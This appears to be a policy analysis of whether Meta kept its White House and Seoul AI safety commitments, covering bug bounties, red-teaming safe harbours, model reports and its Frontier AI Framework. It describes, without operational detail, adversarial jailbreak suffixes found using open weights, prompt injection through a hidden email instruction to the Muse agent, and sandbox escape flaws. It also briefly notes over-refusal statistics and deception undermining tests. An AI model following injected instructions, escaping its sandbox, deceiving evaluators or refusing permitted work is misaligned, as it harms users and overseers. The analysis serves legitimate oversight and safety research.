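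The clearest example of outsiders reporting harmful outputs came from the press. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users registered as minors. Meta called the tests unrepresentative, but after the newspaper shared its findings, Meta blocked such role-play with the Meta AI assistant on minors' accounts. An ordinary user who fills in a feedback form has much less influence than a national newspaper, and Meta does not appear to publish how many forms it receives or what it changes as a result.

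### Legal protection for researchers

AI companies' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get dangerous content out of a model, which safety testers have to do. A tester who breaks these rules could lose their account or, in the worst case, face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that these risks deter useful research. Some companies give selected researchers special access, but they can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass them.

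The paper proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Two of the paper's authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, later worked on the study that scored Meta.

Meta now offers most of the first protection to people looking for security bugs. Meta's *Terms & conditions*, as of May 2026, authorise researchers to test the products in the bounty's scope, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. If researchers follow the rules, Meta promises not to sue them or report them to the police. It also promises not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. If someone else sues a researcher who complied, Meta will make it known that it authorised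 the work.

In return, researchers must use test accounts or get the owner's written consent, stop if they come across other people's data, and give Meta "reasonable time" to fix a flaw before they publish. Meta sets no deadline for itself. It also decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher complied, although it says it will not sue over clear accidents or good-faith violations.

The protection is weaker for the research that Longpre and colleagues were most concerned about. Meta authorises people to test the *security* of its products, but someone who tries to get Meta AI to help with a bioweapon is testing its *safety*, and Meta may not regard the result as a security issue. Meta also doesn't explicitly promise not to act against researchers' accounts. It waives its other terms where they conflict with authorised security research, which should help, but a jailbreak tester could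 not safely rely on that waiver.

### What changes when the weights are open

Open release removes many of these obstacles. A researcher who downloads Llama can test it on their own computer, without an account that Meta could suspend or permission to access Meta's systems. They can run millions of attacks and examine how the model processes each one. But the licence still applies. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, for instance, prohibits intentionally removing safety measures, a standard step in measuring how much a model could help an attacker. Meta seems unlikely to sue an academic over this, but it could easily promise not to.

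Access to open weights has helped researchers find a weakness across the industry. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models, including one built on Meta's original LLaMA, to search automatically for strings of text that made models comply with harmful requests. The search required the weights because it calculated how each change to the text affected the model's answer. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers showed their results to those companies and Meta before publishing.

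When the White House announced the commitments, it said a good reporting system allows flaws to be "found and fixed quickly". Releasing a model openly helps people find flaws but makes them much harder to fix.

| What Meta can do after a report | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | For everyone, sometimes within hours | Only in its own products; others must add their own |
| Retrain the model | Replace the old version for everyone | Publish a new version that users may or may not adopt |
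| Stop someone exploiting the flaw | Suspend the account | Little, if they run their own copy |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible for copies that people have downloaded |

Reporting a flaw in an open model is still worthwhile. A hospital or shop that uses Llama to serve customers has good reason to install a better version or an extra filter once it knows about a problem, and Meta can use the report to improve its next model. A criminal running Llama at home will keep the old version, but they have little need for a jailbreak anyway, since they can train the model not to refuse.

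This also complicates the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. Researchers can disclose a flaw in a closed model once the fix is live, but some copies of an open model will remain vulnerable indefinitely. They must therefore choose between warning legitimate users and keeping the attack from people who would misuse it. One sensible compromise is to tell Meta and the largest hosting companies first, then publish the general method without a working attack.

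These problems now apply to Muse Spark Open. A flaw in it may also exist in Meta's closed Muse models, where Meta can fix it centrally, so outside study of the open version could make the closed ones safer. In May 2026 Meta included both "Meta AI" and "Open source" in the bounty's scope, but "Open source" may cover only ordinary software and not model weights, so it is unclear whether a report of such a flaw would qualify for a reward.

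### The Muse bounty

Meta made its biggest change to the programme on 8 September 2026, when it launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email, make purchases and book travel. Muse is a product, unlike Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, which are models. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. Invited researchers had already tested the agent through a private bounty. Sheasha (2026) announced in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that anyone could now take part in the bounty, with rewards of up to $300,000.

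The new bounty pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, for example by sending an email with an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The attack works by fooling the model, so Meta now offers rewards for finding one kind of unsafe model behaviour. However, it does so because the attack threatens users' data and accounts, and a prompt that only gets Muse to explain how to make a weapon would not obviously qualify.

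The top reward of $300,000 is for escaping the virtual machine. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's own engineers found several flaws that could allow such an escape in the weeks before launch, and that at least one could have exposed sensitive internal databases. A Meta employee told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

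Outsiders soon found more flaws. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one that Meta knew about but had not fixed. Days later, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2026) described a flaw, possibly the same one, that a researcher had submitted through the bounty. It could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds their emails and files. Meta initially gave it the third-highest of five severity ratings and decided to add a clearer warning to Muse. In November, researchers found a chain of flaws that could expose private chats through a single malicious web page (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*).

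These reports show that outsiders are using the bounty and finding serious problems, but they are less reassuring about how quickly Meta acts. A warning helps users be careful but does not fix a flaw, and it is unclear when Meta fixed the one from September or what it paid. By then, Muse had about 2.8 million downloads, according to one estimate cited by Reuters.

### Verdict on outside reports

The verdict on this pledge is "met" from 2023, because adding AI systems to an existing bounty was enough. Meta lost a point in the study for not creating a new bounty, but the public Muse bounty might well earn it that point.

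Meta's bounty mostly rewards security bugs, and it is fair to criticise that scope because the pledge gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness. But the example appears in the option to create new bounties, contests or prizes, and the White House set no minimum scope for companies that extended an existing programme.

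## Did Meta publish the model reports it promised, and keep its broader pledges?

Meta has published a report of some kind on most of its main models, but it has often left out the discussion of bias and the results of adversarial tests that it promised to include. The Muse Spark reports of 2026 include the test results but still almost nothing about bias. Meta has a better record on marking AI-generated content. Its pledges on societal risks and society's greatest challenges are worded so loosely that they would be hard to break.

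### What a report should contain

The sixth White House commitment is the easiest of the eight to check because it is the only one that itself requires companies to publish something.

Under the White House text, companies publish a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope". It should cover:

- the safety evaluations the company ran
- any serious limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
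- the model's effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias"
- the results of the adversarial tests the company used to judge whether the model was fit to release

The first commitment adds that these reports should disclose the company's red-teaming procedures.

The only exception in the text is that companies need to publish safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, only as far as is responsible. This exception does not cover bias or adversarial results. A company could still sensibly keep its most effective attacks secret, but the percentage of attacks that succeeded is of little use to an attacker.

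### The Llama reports

Wang and colleagues split this commitment into seven points and gave Meta five, based on the model card for Llama 3.3. Meta reported the model's capabilities, limitations, intended uses and prohibited uses, along with safety evaluations on hacking, child safety and weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft also got five points, and Anthropic got all seven. Two of Meta's points were easy to earn, since all 16 companies reported capabilities and all except Apple reported prohibited uses.

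Meta lost one point because the card did not report on societal risks such as fairness and bias. The card warns that the model may give biased answers, but that is true of every language model and hardly counts as a discussion of these risks. Meta lost the other point because it described its adversarial testing but did not give the results.

The second zero is a little harsh, because Llama 3.3 was a fairly small update and Meta had published adversarial results for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. That model's technical paper reported, for example, that prompt injection attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time. Still, a developer choosing Llama 3.3 would have had to guess whether the older figures applied.

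Meta had no such excuse for Llama 4, which was a new generation of models. The model card gives exact scores for capabilities, such as 69.8% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but no score for any severe risk. The *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment of Llama 4 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Meta a point for listing the risks it had considered but none for evaluating them, because Meta had not disclosed the results. Meta also got no points for naming outside evaluators or for showing how much its safeguards had reduced the risks.

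Stanford CRFM wanted precise figures, a stricter standard than the White House text sets. Meta's conclusion that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack loosely counts as a result, even without a number. But Meta gave no equivalent conclusion in the model card for chemical and biological weapons or for child safety, so its reporting was still incomplete.

Meta did better on bias, though it reported its results in the Llama 4 launch post and not in the model card. It said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also reported unequal refusals, where a model answers a question from one side of a debate but refuses the equivalent from the other, on fewer than 1% of a set of such questions. These figures cover bias on political and social topics, but they don't show whether the model treats people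 differently because of their race, sex or religion, which most people would expect a section on fairness to cover.

### The Muse reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* provides the missing adversarial testing results, including unfavorable ones, as the pledge intended. Besides the jailbreak results, Meta published results on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of the requests, the worst result of the four models compared. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 8.2%.

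In July Meta published the report on Muse Spark 1.1, again with detailed results, on the day it released the model to developers. FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, is one of the few tests that allow a fair comparison between the two versions. The risk score, where lower is safer, fell from 20.3 for Muse Spark to 12.3 for Muse Spark 1.1.

| Missing item | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
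|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | A general warning | Unequal refusals on under 1% of political questions | No section; about 40% on a related test of five countries | No section |
| Adversarial results | Methods only | No figures for severe risks | 20.3 on FORTRESS, among many others | 12.3 on FORTRESS, among many others |

Neither Muse report has a section on fairness or bias. The closest thing is a test in the first report of how well Muse Spark adapts to people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The test gave the model a person's country, age, gender and education, along with nine examples of answers that person had preferred, and had it predict which of four new answers the person would choose. Muse Spark predicted correctly about 40% of the time in all five countries, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes exceeded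 45%.

The test measures how well Muse Spark personalises its answers, and Meta presents it that way. Similar accuracy across countries is a kind of fairness, but a model could predict everyone's preferences equally well and still recommend lower salaries to women, for example.

Meta's ordinary content-safety tests might have filled some of the gap. They cover dozens of categories of harm in many languages, and Meta measured how often its assistant broke the rules in each, but it published none of the rates. It says only that the assistant met internal requirements, which Meta set partly by looking at competitors' products. Meta has therefore published how often Muse Spark refuses questions about chemical weapons, but not how often the Meta AI assistant mishandles questions about suicide, which it must get far more often.

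The first Muse report covers limitations much better. For example, Meta tested whether the model would reveal personal information where it didn't belong, such as a user's illness in an email to their landlord. On a worst-case measure, Muse Spark revealed 78.3% of personal details in at least one inappropriate setting, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. Meta noted that the test concerned uses such as AI agents, which its assistant did not yet support. Muse Spark 1.1 did support them, but the July report has no section on this problem.

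Reporting on bias arguably matters less when anyone can download the model and test it, and academics have tested Llama models extensively. But a small business using Llama to screen job applicants is unlikely to run its own study, and the argument did not apply to Muse Spark while its weights were private.

It is too early to fully judge Meta's reporting on Muse Wonder, because the company apparently still has to publish a longer report and the White House text sets no deadline for it.

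### Marking AI-generated content

Meta scored four out of four on this commitment for developing AudioSeal, a watermark for AI-generated speech, and for putting visible markers on photorealistic AI images. It also described building tools to detect such markers at scale and worked on shared standards through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the points for actual work, although it could have received them by default, as many companies did, because Llama 3.3 produces only text. The commitment calls for "robust" mechanisms, but the researchers did not test whether Meta's still work after an image is cropped or a clip is re-recorded.

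### Research on societal risks

In the seventh commitment, companies promise to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta scored three out of four. It got the research point for publishing safety studies and free safety tools for developers, and the privacy point for a guide to generative AI and expanding its privacy teams.

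Meta did not earn the point for trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. Wang and colleagues awarded it for evidence that a company had such a team and gave it enough resources or authority. They found evidence that Meta supported the engineers who built its safety tools, but none about the power of its trust and safety staff. Only Google, whose team reviews products before launch, and Inflection, whose team can block malicious users, earned the point.

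Meta has since given some evidence that its safety staff have authority. Meta says its Director of Alignment and Risk was one of two key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level. However, that decision concerned catastrophic risks, and it is still unclear whether anyone in trust and safety could delay a launch over bias or misinformation.

The promise to protect children is the hardest to judge. The researchers gave Meta this point for its work with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, despite their concern about end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so Meta cannot scan it for abuse.

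It is unclear whether encryption counts as a failure to protect children, because Meta also promised to advance privacy in the same sentence of the commitment. Encryption does that, including for children whose messages a stalker or criminal might otherwise read. The White House did not explain how to weigh one aim against the other. The promise was also about AI, so it may not apply to encryption, which is a feature of Meta's messaging services and not of its AI models.

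How Meta's chatbots treat children is more relevant. In August 2025, a few months after the Wall Street Journal's report on sexual role-play, Reuters reported that Meta's rules, set out in an internal document, had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. By 2026 it was testing its assistant against separate, stricter rules for users under 18, but it published no figures for those tests either.

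Whether Meta kept its promise on child protection therefore depends on how one reads the promise, and more evidence would not settle the disagreement. Meta kept it if partnerships with charities are enough. Meta broke it, at least for a time, if protecting children means keeping chatbots from flirting with them. If the promise extends to private messages, the answer depends on how much privacy one would give up to protect children.

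Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by crediting useful steps regardless of a company's other conduct. This let them treat 16 companies consistently, but it also made the point easy to earn. They question whether such broad commitments mean much, and recommend that future ones state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The commitment on public reports comes much closer to that standard, so Meta's omissions there are easy to identify.

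### Society's greatest challenges

In the eighth commitment, companies agree to support frontier AI that can help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. They also promise to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand AI. Meta got two of three points, one for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and one for a free course it built with Georgia Tech on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

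The evidence for both points comes from pages Meta published in 2022, before it made the commitment. Meta could have kept the commitment by continuing its existing work, but these pages can't show that it did. The climate work also predates the first Llama model, so it is weak evidence of support for "frontier AI systems" in the White House's sense.

Meta's open releases give it a better argument. Publishing Llama 3.1 405B gave universities and hospitals a model close to the frontier that they could adapt for their own research. This supports the development of useful AI fairly directly, and the commitment does not require Meta to find cures itself.

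None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Meta had run a forum in which randomly chosen members of the public discussed how chatbots should behave, but the researchers decided that the forum gathered people's views without teaching them about the technology. That seems a little strict. The researchers did not mention Meta's system cards, which are modest but help people understand what its consumer AI features do.

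### Verdicts on reporting and the broader pledges

| Pledge | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Partly met, partly missed | Meta reported capabilities, limits and uses, but left adversarial results out of the Llama 3.3 card and figures for severe risks out of Llama 4's; only Llama 4's launch post gave figures on bias |
| Marking AI content | Met | Meta built watermarks, labels and detection tools, though how robust they are is unclear |
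| Research on societal risks | Met for safety research and privacy; unverifiable for trust and safety teams and child protection | Meta has not shown what authority its trust and safety staff have, and the White House set no standard for protecting children |
| Society's greatest challenges | Met | Open models support outside research, and the training and public information that Meta provides are enough for such loose wording |

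## Did Meta's safety framework meet the Seoul requirements on time?

Meta met the deadline by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The framework covers most of what the companies promised in Seoul. It is weakest on who at Meta is accountable and how outsiders could check that the company follows its own rules.

### The deadline

The deadline was the summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Meta (2025) announced its framework and described it as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul.

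Four of the other 15 original signatories seem to have published frameworks by then: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean internet company Naver. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks that September, including Magic, a start-up that signed the commitments later.

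Several more companies published theirs around the time of the summit. There were 12 frameworks by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. By then 20 companies had signed the commitments. Eight of them still had no framework that November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu among the companies without one. Meta was therefore early compared with most signatories.

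Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 after signing the commitments in Seoul but before publishing its framework. The deadline allowed this, but the framework covers only Meta's "forthcoming" models, so Meta never had to rate the ones it had already released.

### Outcomes, scenarios and thresholds

Meta built the framework around six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each outcome must have a plausible cause that Meta can simulate, and must do devastating harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently achieve it at that scale, cost or level of skill.

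For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward it. It then identifies the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an ability the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Automated break-ins at well-protected companies | Carrying out a whole attack cheaply or quickly, for example to demand a ransom | Solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional |
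| Automated attacks on popular software before anyone can fix it | Finding and exploiting flaws that would take experts at least a month to find | Finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code |
| Widespread economic damage from scams | Running long scams from the first message to moving the money | Planning many steps ahead and using software tools |
| Less skilled people obtaining known, medium-impact weapons | Small groups succeeding at complex chemical or biological work | Graduate-level science, explained for non-experts |
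| Skilled people obtaining high-impact biological weapons | Producing a dangerous agent at scale, or making a lesser one as dangerous | PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty |
| Skilled people developing new high-impact biological weapons | Speeding up the development of an agent with new capabilities | PhD-level skill and the use of biological design software |

Meta then rates each model by how much it would help someone carry out these scenarios. Each rating also has rules for protecting the model's weights.

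| Risk threshold | What Meta finds | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases it |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not make any scenario possible | Withholds it unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent this in the planned deployment | Stops developing it |

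### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose Meta is training a model for open release and wants to know whether the model could help a small group with little training do complex chemical or biological work.

Meta first compares the planned model with similar existing ones to estimate roughly what it will be able to do. It then tests an early checkpoint for the abilities the scenario requires: graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. If the checkpoint lacks the PhD-level skill, Meta continues training and typically tests again near the end.

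If the finished model has all three abilities, Meta tests it further, perhaps with an uplift study like the one it ran for Llama 3.1. If, for example, 2 of 20 teams produced a workable plan using existing resources, and 3 of 20 did so when they also had the model, Meta would probably see no significant uplift, rate the model as moderate risk and publish the weights.

If 9 of 20 teams succeeded with the model, Meta would probably rate it high risk and withhold the weights. It could still offer the model through its own app if refusals, filters and monitoring reduced the risk to moderate.

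Now suppose the teams could carry out the entire scenario with the model but never without it. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to a catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining restricted materials. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and retest the model, which could then move down to high risk. If it found none, it would keep development paused until it had adequate safeguards.

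Meta says the science cannot yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", so senior staff make the final judgement. If 5 out of 20 teams succeeded, for example, two reasonable people could disagree about whether that was significant, and the framework would not settle the matter. These numbers are invented because Meta gives none.

### How easily could a dangerous model pass?

Critics most often object to the word "uniquely". Under Meta's definition, a model poses critical risk only if a threat scenario "would not occur" without it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Read literally, the definition would exempt both of two equally dangerous models, because an attacker without access to one could use the other.

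This matters less for release than for development, because Meta also promises to withhold high-risk models, and a model does not have to be unique to count as high-risk. But Meta measures uplift against what people already have, and it defines an uplift study as one where the control group can use "existing AI models". In the example above, a competitor might publish an equally capable open model before Meta ran its study. The control teams could then use that model, and 9 out of 20 teams might succeed in each group. Meta's model would then drop from high risk to moderate, even though it had not changed.

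That result is reasonable if the competitor's model is open, since withholding Meta's would protect few people, but much less so if the competitor's model is closed, because attackers could strip the safeguards only from Meta's. In a fair study, the control teams would use the competitor's product with its safeguards on, but Meta does not say it would do this.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model helps one more team in 20 succeed than the last, no single release looks significant, but after eight releases the number of successful teams has risen from 2 to 10. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". It also gives the argument on Meta's side, that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead.

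Other companies face the same problem, and some have chosen fixed baselines. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, OpenAI measures what a novice could do with its model against what they could do with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for weapons risks.

Meta could also avoid stopping development by planning a narrower release. A model reaches the critical threshold only if safeguards cannot control the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If Meta could not make a model safe for the public, it could propose releasing it to only 50 vetted researchers. The Seoul text allows thresholds to depend on how a company deploys a model, and 50 vetted researchers are less likely to misuse one than millions of public users. But a narrow release does not make a stolen model less dangerous, and it may not help if the model behaves in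 ways its developers cannot control.

The line between high and critical risk is also unclear for scenarios that Meta defines partly by cost. Criminals already run long scams, for example, so the new threat would be automating them "for significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". A model that made scams much cheaper would provide significant uplift, which is high risk, but might also make the scenario possible, which is critical. The difference is clearer for weapons, where helping with some of the work is not the same as enabling a novice to do all of it. Meta would not release a model with either rating, but it would stop development only if the risk were critical.

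Another weakness is that the early tests check whether a model has "all" the abilities that a scenario requires. The Center for AI Policy objected that a model could help with one important step and still avoid stricter measures. An attacker who is a trained chemist, for example, might need help with only one step. Meta can test such a model more thoroughly if comparison with similar models gives it reason to, but the framework does not clearly require this.

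Finally, the framework covers only misuse by people. The Center for AI Policy thought it strange to leave out the risks of AI agents acting on their own when experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Meta mentions automated AI research only because it could make a model more capable in the listed areas, and deception only because it could make tests unreliable. Meta says it wants to concentrate on urgent risks instead of "theoretical" ones. The omission did not break the pledge, because the Seoul text does not list the risks a framework must cover. Meta added loss of control in the second version.

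### How open release shaped the framework

In its announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta wrote that "Open sourcing AI is not optional" and called open sourcing essential to American leadership. In the framework, Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly but promises to withhold any model that gives significant uplift. The Center for AI Policy called it a "refreshing concession" for Meta to admit that some models may be too dangerous to release.

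The best argument for the framework is that it gave Meta a written rule for deciding which models were unsuitable for open release. Meta had already accepted in 2023 that some models were. A rule against releasing dangerous models restricts an open developer more than a closed one, because a closed developer can often add safeguards and sell access anyway.

Meta's commitment to openness still affected the framework in several ways, including its attention to benefits. Meta says it will weigh risks against benefits for any model below the critical threshold. That includes high-risk models, but elsewhere Meta says it "will not release" them. The ban is the more specific rule, so the better reading is that benefits cannot justify releasing a high-risk model, but Meta should have said so. The Seoul text does not mention benefits in its rules on thresholds, and Meta admits that neither risks nor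 benefits are easy to measure.

The safeguards are a bigger problem. Meta gives four examples, and most of them depend on Meta controlling access to the model:

| Safeguard | Effect on an open model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests | Others can train the refusals out |
| Filtering misuse and responding to it | Works only in Meta's own products |
| Screening for sanctions and blocking some countries | May slow the first downloads, but people can pass on copies |
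| Releasing the model in stages | Gives others time to prepare before the full release |

A high-risk model can therefore become moderate-risk fairly easily if Meta keeps the weights private, but it is hard to see how it could if Meta releases them. Meta does not state this consequence of its rules explicitly.

Meta also promises to test the safeguards on "models that are not being considered for external release," possibly with jailbreak attempts. It makes no equally clear promise for models it plans to publish, although it says its evaluations take the planned release into account. Safeguards on open models face the most determined attacks, so Meta should at least have promised to test those too.

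The framework also does too little to account for the fact that open release is permanent. Meta says it tests a model with the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use, and may consider barriers such as the cost of computing power and access to laboratories. These checks are sensible, but the barriers can fall after release. If a model is safe to publish only because laboratory work is expensive, Meta cannot recall it when that work becomes cheap. Meta lists better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for future research, but this would only reveal the problem, not fix it.

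### How it compares with other frameworks

METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine common elements in March 2025, and Meta's had all but a schedule for evaluations. It was one of seven that set conditions for halting development, which Amazon's and xAI's did not. In December, METR credited Meta with an evaluation schedule too, making it one of six companies with all nine elements. Meta's revision of the framework as version 1.1 may explain the change, though METR may have read the text more generously.

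Meta did worse on the range of risks its framework covered. Only Meta and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, limited their frameworks to hacking and weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all covered AI systems that automate AI research, and xAI covered loss of control.

METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went further, scoring the same 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

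| Subject | Meta | Median company | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Meta came fourth overall, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. It scored highest of any company for modelling how a disaster might happen, because it published concrete scenarios, and for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate. It scored only 10% for defining how well safeguards must work, because it refers to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without giving a measurable standard. It scored zero for internal audits.

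All the scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard for a young industry. They also scored only what companies wrote, so a company could do well by making promises it did not keep. The above-average score for Meta's framework is therefore weak evidence of how Meta behaved. AI Lab Watch, another rating project that looked at safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5%, compared with 20% for Google DeepMind.

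### Verdicts on the Seoul commitments

These verdicts are about what Meta put in the framework.

| Seoul commitment | Verdict | Passage in Meta's framework | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the Paris summit | Met | "In line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" | Meta published it a week early |
| Risk assessment (I) | Met | "an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint" | Meta also tests near the end of training and considers the planned release |
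| Thresholds (II) | Met | "a set of thresholds that prompt particular measures" | Meta explains them and gives examples, though no numbers |
| Safeguards (III) | Met, in outline | "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" | Meta gives examples but no standard for whether they work |
| Stopping (IV) | Met | "we will stop development" | Meta commits to halting development at critical risk and withholding high-risk models |
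| Investment (V) | Met | "developed and open sourced an evaluation called CyberSecEval" | Meta points to a tool it built and to further research, but not to how much it spends |
| Governance (VI) | Unverifiable | "a leadership team" | Meta describes how it makes decisions, but not who makes them or with what resources |
| Transparency (VII) | Reinterpreted | "a greater degree of transparency as to how a model works" | Meta presents open release as transparency, but the pledge is about how it manages risk |
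| Outsiders' role (VIII) | Partly met, partly missed | "external subject matter experts where relevant" | Meta explains how experts help assess risks, but not whether anyone outside checks that it follows the framework |

Meta made its rules public by publishing the framework, and it promised to keep publishing model cards and research papers, which can show how it tests its models. But the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text calls for transparency about how companies put their commitments into practice. For example, the public should be able to find out which risk rating a model received and who approved its release. Meta did not promise to publish that information, and nobody can learn it from a model's weights.

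Meta could have supplied the missing part of the last commitment with a single sentence, even one admitting that there were no outside checks.

The Center for AI Policy said Meta "should be commended for fulfilling their commitments", though it objected to the framework's content. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter, listing Meta as one of ten original signatories, out of 16, that had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave no company a grade above B- and gave six an F. The two judgements are compatible because Meta delivered the promised document but left out some of the required explanations.

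The verdict on stopping is the most generous in the table. In Seoul, the companies promised to act when a model reached "pre-defined thresholds", but Meta's process lets it add a scenario after a model has reached the critical threshold and then move the model down to high risk. This only allows Meta to resume development, and it would still need further safeguards before releasing the model to the public. The loophole would be serious if it allowed release.

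Meta also left it unclear which models the framework covers. The introduction uses the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but the glossary includes only models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, a definition that would leave out most of the models Meta has released since. The introduction is the better guide because it cites the Seoul commitments.

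## Has Meta followed its own framework since?

Meta has published risk ratings for its main Muse models, and each time it concluded that safeguards made the model fit to release. It does not appear to have published any for Llama 4, the only flagship model it released under the first framework. Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can now download, is the hardest release to reconcile with Meta's current rules.

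The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to write safety rules and to follow them. Paragraph VI opens with the duty to follow them, so Meta's releases since February 2025 matter as much as the framework's wording.

### Llama 4, the first test

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. The framework allowed Meta to release a model only if its risk was moderate, or if safeguards had reduced it to moderate. The release therefore implies that Meta rated Llama 4's risk as moderate, unless it thought the framework did not cover the model. It may have thought so, because the framework's glossary limited coverage to models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones.

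The model card gives only part of a rationale. It includes a reassuring conclusion on hacking but none on chemical and biological weapons. Meta did not assign the models to any of the three risk levels.

Meta did not break its framework by staying silent, because it never promised there to publish ratings. Staff could have rated the models and kept the results internal. But the silence does fall short of the Seoul pledge on transparency, because the public cannot verify whether Meta applied its new rules to the Llama 4 models, the first major ones they should have covered.

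Meta's June 2026 report on Muse Spark Contemplating includes later evidence about what Maverick's rating should have been. Maverick scored 41.2% on a practical test of molecular biology, 26.1% on one of virology and 44.9% on one of dangerous human pathogens. The virology score was slightly above the expert average. The first framework listed PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty among the abilities that a weapons scenario would require, so that score would have been a good reason to test further. Meta could not have known it at the time, though, because the test is newer than Llama 4.

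Both versions of the framework let Meta re-rate older models when it revises the rules, but the company does not appear to have re-rated Llama 4. Re-rating the model would not recall any copies, but it would show whether the 2025 decision still looks right.

Llama 4 also drew accusations that Meta had trained it on the questions in public benchmarks. A Meta executive called this "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). The accusation matters less for severe risks, because a company that inflates benchmark scores to look capable would have the opposite incentive on weapons tests, where a low score helps it get permission to release a model.

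### What changed in version 2

Meta dated the second version of its framework 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark.

| Subject | First framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
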